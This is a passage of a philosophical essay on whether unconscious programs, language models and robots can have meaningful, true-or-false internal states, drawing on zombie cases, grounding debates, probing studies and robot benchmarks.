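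The representational theory implies the weak thesis, since it makes experiences a kind of intentional state. Kriegel has combined it with the moderate thesis by saying that all content comes from experience and that experience is itself a form of tracking. Pautz points out that this combination has every problem the causal theories have. If links to the world cannot determine whether a thought is about dogs or dog parts, and experience is one of those links, then experience cannot determine it either.

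### A nurse without experience

A zombie, in philosophy, is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. In a complete physical duplicate of the hospital where everyone is a zombie, light from a therapy dog would reach the nurse's eyes, she would say "There's a dog in the corridor", and a porter would go out and put it on a lead.

On a causal or function-based theory, her sentence is true, because her words have the same causes and history as the conscious nurse's. If the moderate thesis applies to all possible beings, her sentence is usually neither true nor false, because no conscious speaker has ever given the words a meaning. A single zombie living among us, however, could use English words that conscious people had made meaningful. Kriegel's theory is an exception, because its ideal interpreter could assign content in a world without consciousness. According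 to Pitt, Declan Smithies denies that a zombie could think at all, because genuine reasoning must have contents accessible to consciousness.

People would ordinarily explain the porter's success by saying that the nurse told him something true. Someone who denies that the zombie nurse's sentence is true can instead say that dogs cause a certain state in the zombie, the state causes certain sounds, and the sounds send the porter to the dog. But if this explains the porter's success without appealing to truth, the same explanation works for the conscious nurse. The porter's success therefore does not show that the zombie's words have content, nor does it support the view that only the conscious nurse's words do.

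When the photograph of the Labrador fools the zombie nurse, the porter finds no dog. Her state matched the corridor the first time but not this time, so it is natural to call the first state true and the second false. The conscious nurse also has the dog in mind in a way that the zombie does not. This difference is large, but it seems to concern what it is like to understand the sentence, not whether the sentence is right.

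Many philosophers think zombies are impossible because they hold that experience is physical. The impossibility of zombies would not settle the question about the robot, because the robot is not a physical duplicate of anyone.

### What each thesis implies for a program

The table assumes that a program is never conscious and that each thesis applies to it:

| Thesis | What follows for D |
|---|---|
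| Weak | Nothing; D may have content because of its causes or its function |
| Moderate, by dispositions | No content of its own, because D can never cause a conscious thought in the robot |
| Moderate, by functional links | No content of its own, because the robot has no conscious states for D to be linked to |
| Moderate, by ideal interpretation | Whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it |
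| Strong | No content, and on Pitt's version the engineers cannot lend it any |
| Representational theory | Content, if D tracks dogs in the right way |

The entry for ideal interpretation is surprising because Kriegel's condition, as Pitt states it, covers any unconscious item, including one that doesn't belong to a conscious being. So D could be true or false in a robot that feels nothing, if an ideal interpreter would take it to mean that a dog is in the corridor. Its content would depend on conscious thoughts that somebody could have, even if nobody has them. In practice this is close to Dennett's view, though Dennett did not think interpretation had to rest on experience.

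Applying the theses to the program also requires an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "all" in the strong and moderate theses refers only to actual intentional states. Both are therefore compatible with the claim that there could have been states whose content had nothing to do with consciousness. In 1950 every strong chess player was conscious, but it did not follow that an unconscious machine could never play well. Similarly, even if all content so far has come from experience, a new kind of robot might be the first exception.

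To rule out meaningful thoughts in a program without consciousness, one has to show that nothing except experience could produce content. One way is to show that being about something just is having a certain kind of experience. Then no machine could have thoughts about anything without experience, just as there could be no water without H₂O. Pitt seems to hold this view, but the arguments from duplicates and brains in vats do not establish the identity, because they show at most that experience is enough for content.

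Mendelovici and Bourget have argued more directly for the missing step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they find it mysterious how merely tracking something could make it available to reason with, or make it something a subject "entertained". The point about reasoning is fair against a thermostat but weaker against the two-sensor robot, which draws conclusions from DOG(corridor) and can withdraw them. If entertaining a thought means having it consciously, no unconscious robot can do it, but that follows from the definition and does not show that the robot's states cannot be true or false.

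## Language models and the robots they control (2020 to 2026)

Around 2020, language models trained only on text began to write fluent prose. They seemed to be clear examples of systems that used symbols but had no sensors. Such a model can write pages about what dogs eat and why they bark at strangers, but it has had less contact with dogs than the corridor robot, which has a camera.

A language model first splits text into pieces, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Engineers call these pieces tokens, a word philosophers use differently. The model replaces each piece with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers of arithmetic, each of which adjusts every piece's vector based on the others. "Bat" begins with the same vector in every sentence, but after a few layers its vector near "cave" differs from its vector near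 "cricket". The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next piece.

Training adjusts the numbers in this arithmetic so that the piece that came next in the text becomes more probable. Suppose the text says "The dog barked" and the model gives "barked" a probability of 0.2 after "The dog". Engineers measure the error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.25 lowers the error to 1.39. The procedure uses only the text and never checks whether a dog barked. After a vast number of such adjustments, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

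### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that nothing could learn meaning from this kind of training. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the islanders, although it has never seen most of the things they write about, such as coconuts.

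The octopus manages small talk, but Bender and Koller thought it would fail when the islander asked for advice on building a coconut catapult or for help fighting off a bear with some sticks. This was a poor prediction about language models, which now give sensible answers to such questions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* therefore retells the story with an octopus so skilled that the islanders may never notice the change. This version predicts no failure and relies instead on the idea behind Fodor's war and chess game, that relations among signals cannot determine what the signals are about.

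The octopus is presumably conscious but has no direct contact with coconuts, so the story supports causal theories of meaning at least as well as theories based on experience. The octopus does have indirect contact with coconuts, because the signals come from people who have seen and eaten them.

### Borrowed words

Suppose ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke, who has just read this sentence and knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it to a friend. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. Although Luke could not tell the two men apart, his word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from a community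 whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A language model gets its words from the same community as Luke, so if it produces the sentence about Peano, its word may refer to him just as Luke's does. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, which they do not claim to have settled. They ask only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. The word "dog" on a warning sign refers to dogs even though its aboutness is derived.

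Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, answer that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning only by intending to. Kripke had noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add the case of Sita, who mistakes a sports bat stuck in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means a sports bat. Her statement still seems false, so her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, and that its sentences have only the meanings that readers pretend they have.

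Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions. When Sita says "bat", she has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she intends the animal if the first concept leads her to speak. They do not think such intentions are wholly inaccessible to consciousness, but they explain how an intention fixes the meaning using only concepts and their effects. An unconscious machine with two suitable internal states might therefore have the intentions they require. They deny that language models have such states, partly because they think a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever meaning the word has. That is true only of the first vector, since the later ones, which determine the next word, differ with the context. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that a model could not keep the two meanings apart, though it doesn't show that any of the vectors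 means a flying mammal.

They also imagine a community whose texts look exactly like English texts but mean something different. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same numbers inside it as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. But Putnam's two planets show that the same internal state can go with different meanings, and nobody concludes from this that people's words refer to nothing.

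The appeal to a community is less helpful for explaining what happens inside the model. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Rhee (2026) accepts that a model's words may refer through their history, but notes that this does not explain how the model selects among the many things associated with a name. "Paris" has separate histories leading to the French city and the Texan town. When a model correctly answers a question about the town, something in its vectors must have picked out the town rather than the city.

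### Functions acquired in training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for meaning in these internal states. Their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* went online in 2023, and the final version appeared in February 2026. They restate Harnad's question about grounding symbols for systems that use vectors, and answer it with a function-based theory. On their view, an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

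1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. A process of selection, such as training, favored the state because it carries this information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have read or heard about it, and a model's training text connects the model with uranium in a similar way. The second condition is harder, because training a model to predict text rewards states that fit the text, whether or not the text is true. Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers make the preferred kind more probable. If the raters prefer accurate answers, this training favors states that carry information about the world. Such a state can then be false, as on other function-based theories.

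The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model's states are about anything, since models are already impressive without it. Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is separate from how impressive it is. Many simple animals, for example, have states with content. Their reply seems right, but what the raters reward poses a more serious difficulty.

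Suppose raters judge 100 answers and are mistaken about 5 of them. A state that tracked the truth would lead to 95 approved answers, while one that tracked the raters' opinions would lead to 100. Training would favor the second state, so that state's function might be to indicate what raters believe. This is the problem of depth again, with the raters in place of the camera's sensor. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a related complaint. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, whereas a model's training depends on the approval of people who have their own contact with the world.

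For some tasks, developers can do without raters and reward a model when the program it writes passes a set of tests, or when a computer accepts its proof. In those cases, a state that tracked people's opinions would do worse than one that tracked what works. But a text-only model still has to rely on what people write and approve when the subject is dogs.

The theory also leads to a case like Swampman. Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting numbers happen to match those of a trained one exactly. The two would answer every question the same way, but the untrained model's states would mean nothing until further training gave them functions. On this view, no one can determine whether a model's states have content just by talking to it, or even by examining every number inside it.

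*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the argument achieves if it is not evidence that models understand language. Mollo and Millière say that content does not imply understanding, a mind or consciousness. Their conclusion would still matter to the dispute about D, because a state with the right kind of history could be true or false even in a system that understood nothing.

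### Thought without senses

The replies so far are attempts to find a connection between language models and the world. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks instead whether a thinker needs senses at all. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed in empty air, who sees nothing and whose limbs do not touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images.

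A pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses, could presumably think that one plus one is two, and perhaps prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could think that it exists and that something causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp what red is, and it could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because it would have no connection with him. Chalmers argues that pure thinkers are possible because we can conceive of them and nobody has found a hidden obstacle. There is good evidence that some human concepts depend on the senses, but much less that all of them do, and the concept of two seems unlikely to.

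If the pure thinker could also exchange text, it could read that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, and then think about him much as people think about historical figures they have only read about. It would still have at best a partial grasp of red. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses is not in itself a reason to deny that language models can think, although there may be other reasons.

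A program may be unable to have meaningful thoughts because it lacks consciousness. Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as beings without senses who are conscious and experience their own reasoning, whereas the corridor robot has a camera but no experience. If pure thinkers are possible, then some kinds of thought do not require sensors, but this does not show that a program without consciousness could have a thought. Someone who thinks all meaning comes from experience could accept everything Chalmers says about arithmetic.

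### Reading a network's internal states

Engineers can also examine a model's internal vectors with a probe, a small program that tries to read some fact from them. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and is usually close to (3, 1) when a text is about a dog and (1, 2) when it is not. With weights of 1 and −1, the probe gives about 2 in the first case and about −1 in the second, so a positive result indicates that the text is about a dog. Researchers use labeled examples to find suitable weights, then test the probe on new examples.

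A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The corridor robot's battery might grow slightly warmer whenever the software processes an image of a dog. A probe could then detect dogs from the battery's temperature, even though nothing in the robot responds to that temperature. Researchers test whether a state affects behavior by changing it and observing what happens. Switching on D would make the robot brake, but warming the battery would not.

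In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same type as a language model on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict the next move. It learned to suggest legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

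The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's vectors. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. The researchers also altered the vectors as if one disc had changed color, and checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the alteration and 0.12 with it. So the network was using something like a record of the board to predict moves.

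The first successful probes had to be more complicated than a weighted sum. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported that a weighted sum was enough if the probe labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". In the later layers, this probe was right about more than 99% of squares. The network had recorded whether the disc on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. D calls for the same caution, because the label an engineer gives a state may not be the best description of what it tracks. In a later post about their paper, Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states could be partly or wholly "alien" to human concepts.

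Mollo and Millière use the Othello network as their best evidence that predicting text can sometimes give an internal state a function that involves more than text. Othello is a favorable example because anything that follows its rules is a game of Othello, so the network does not need a connection to any particular board or set of discs. A record of which dogs are in which corridors would need such a connection, because the same relations could hold among foxes on another planet.

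Some results from larger worlds have been less impressive. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they trained it further to predict forces, its answers did not fit Newton's law of gravitation. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has an accurate internal model, even where researchers can decode parts of one.

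### A direction for truth

Other researchers have looked for an internal state that distinguishes true statements from false ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probe classified 71% of sentences correctly with one language model and 83% with another.

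Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that such probes, when trained on plain statements, often failed on statements negated with "not". A probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements, so these probes were apparently detecting something else that correlated with truth in the training statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found that two directions in the space of vectors matter. Movement along the first depends on whether a statement is true. Movement along the second depends on this too, but reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on plain statements cannot separate the two and adds them together. If each contributes one unit, the totals are:

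| Statement | First direction | Second direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe separates the first two statements easily but cannot separate the last two. A probe that used only the first direction would get all four right. The researchers' improved method classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had shown in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that changing a model's vectors along a similar direction could make it treat false statements as true, so these states affect what models do. But Haller and colleagues found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) that the separation between true and false statements weakens as the wording becomes less like the text the model learned from.

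If researchers perfected the method, they would find a state that varies with the truth of sentences and influences the model's answers. This state would not by itself give the sentences their meaning, because the researchers decided which sentences were true by reading them as English. The state might also track what most people believe or what reliable authors tend to write, which almost always match the truth on ordinary facts about cities. Intervening on the state cannot settle which of these it represents, because an intervention shows only what the state does. Its content also depends on what it responds to and, according to function-based theories, on why training produced it.

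Having the same arrangement as the things they supposedly represent is also not enough to give a model's vectors meaning. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that text-only models arrange colors in nearly the same way as models that also process images. Mollo and Millière agree that a matching arrangement may contribute to meaning but deny that it is sufficient, because for almost any arrangement it is easy to find some set of objects that matches it. Cameras and motors can help narrow down which objects the vectors represent.

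### From words to movements

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bracket in the tray", and produces movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) is a simple example. One part of the network turns the image into vectors like those for words, so the rest of the network can process both together. The network outputs a series of whole numbers from 0 to 255 that specify how far to move and turn the robot's hand and how wide to open it. If the scale for sideways movement runs from 5 cm left to 5 cm right, each number covers about 0.04 cm, and 179 means roughly 2 cm to the right. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

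Newer models, such as Physical Intelligence's π series, can produce smooth sequences of movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps. Developers train these models on combinations of images, instructions, joint positions and recorded movements. According to Mollo and Millière, at least some of the models' internal states then persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. In an earlier system called SayCan, a language model broke an instruction into steps that a separate controller carried out, and nobody adjusted the language model based on the results. On Mollo and Millière's theory, having a robot's body therefore gave SayCan's language model no new content.

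However, much current training is imitation. People operate a robot by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce their movements. Arguably, its states have the function of matching the operator rather than detecting brackets, just as a text model's states might have the function of matching the raters. Training on the robot's own results weakens this objection. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) also learned from its own successes and failures, which makes it more like the rat that learned when to press a bar.

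These systems now do useful work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

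A robot could hardly pack parts this reliably unless its internal states varied with where the parts were and guided its hands accordingly. That is enough to reject the old complaint that such programs only exchange symbols for other symbols. A causal theorist also has a much stronger case here than with the corridor robot, whose only response to a dog is to stop. To pick up a bracket, a robot has to respond to its distance, position and shape, and if it reached for a flat photograph of one, its grasp would soon fail. If the robot learned from such failures, its states would more plausibly be about solid brackets than about patterns on a sensor.

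The success rate does not show which of the robot's internal states are false when it fails. In the 4% of attempts that failed, the robot may have located the part wrongly, or located it correctly and then dropped it. Only the first would be anything like a false belief. Researchers could investigate this by using a probe to read the part's position from the network, comparing it with the real position, and changing the internal value to see whether the hand moves to match. They would still have to explain why the state is about the bracket and not about, say, whatever fits the gripper in that way.

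The simulated humanoid handles only simulated objects. Its success suggests that the model's internal states, shaped largely by human writing and other recorded data, contain information that can guide a body. On Mollo and Millière's theory, though, the test adds little to what those states mean unless its results later change the model.

Neither result favors causal theories over theories based on experience. Searle allowed in 1980 that a robot might behave exactly like a person and still have no thoughts, so he would not have predicted a lower score. Causal theorists expect success to come from the same connections that they think give the states their meaning. Both sides can therefore accept the 96% score, and would also accept a perfect one.

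### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think intelligence doesn't require a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no connection to anything beyond the signals themselves, but that the other three do, because an agent must be able to tell better results from worse ones and find out what its actions change. The agent's surroundings can be digital, though. Their example is a program that tries to earn money on the internet by selling small pieces of software and data work, and does more of whatever pays best.

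The example is a good argument that feedback need not come through limbs. If the program has learned to use one of its states as a record of its bank balance, that state can be wrong, and the program may then fail to pay a bill. But Ma and Narayanan classify consciousness in advance as a feature of human intelligence and not of intelligence in general, so they do not show that it is unnecessary for meaning.

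In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) objects to any account that relies on one missing ingredient, including grounding, and lists 23 separate requirements. This is a reason to doubt that grounding is enough for general intelligence, but it gives little support to the idea that a body is necessary. Bakshi cites the view that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience, but also concedes that humans are the only example of general intelligence we can study.

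Cojocariu makes a more direct challenge, arguing that living things achieve grounding through experience, before they have any language. A cat stalking a mouse tracks its position and speed very precisely, and the mouse matters to the cat. A child similarly comes to know cats by seeing and touching them, and the word "cat" then attaches to that existing connection. Language models have learned how "cat" relates to other words but have nothing for it to attach to. Cojocariu adds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of words.

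This may well describe how children learn, and it explains why more text might never supply what a text-only model lacks. It is a weaker objection to a robot that has learned by handling things, since the robot has a history of encounters too. Cojocariu could answer that the robot does not experience these encounters and that nothing matters to it. But on this account the cat's connection with the mouse has no truth condition, and content arises only when language joins what experience has already formed. Experience alone would then not make a state true or false, and Cojocariu would still have to explain why adding words to encounters with the world could do so for a cat or a child but not for a robot.
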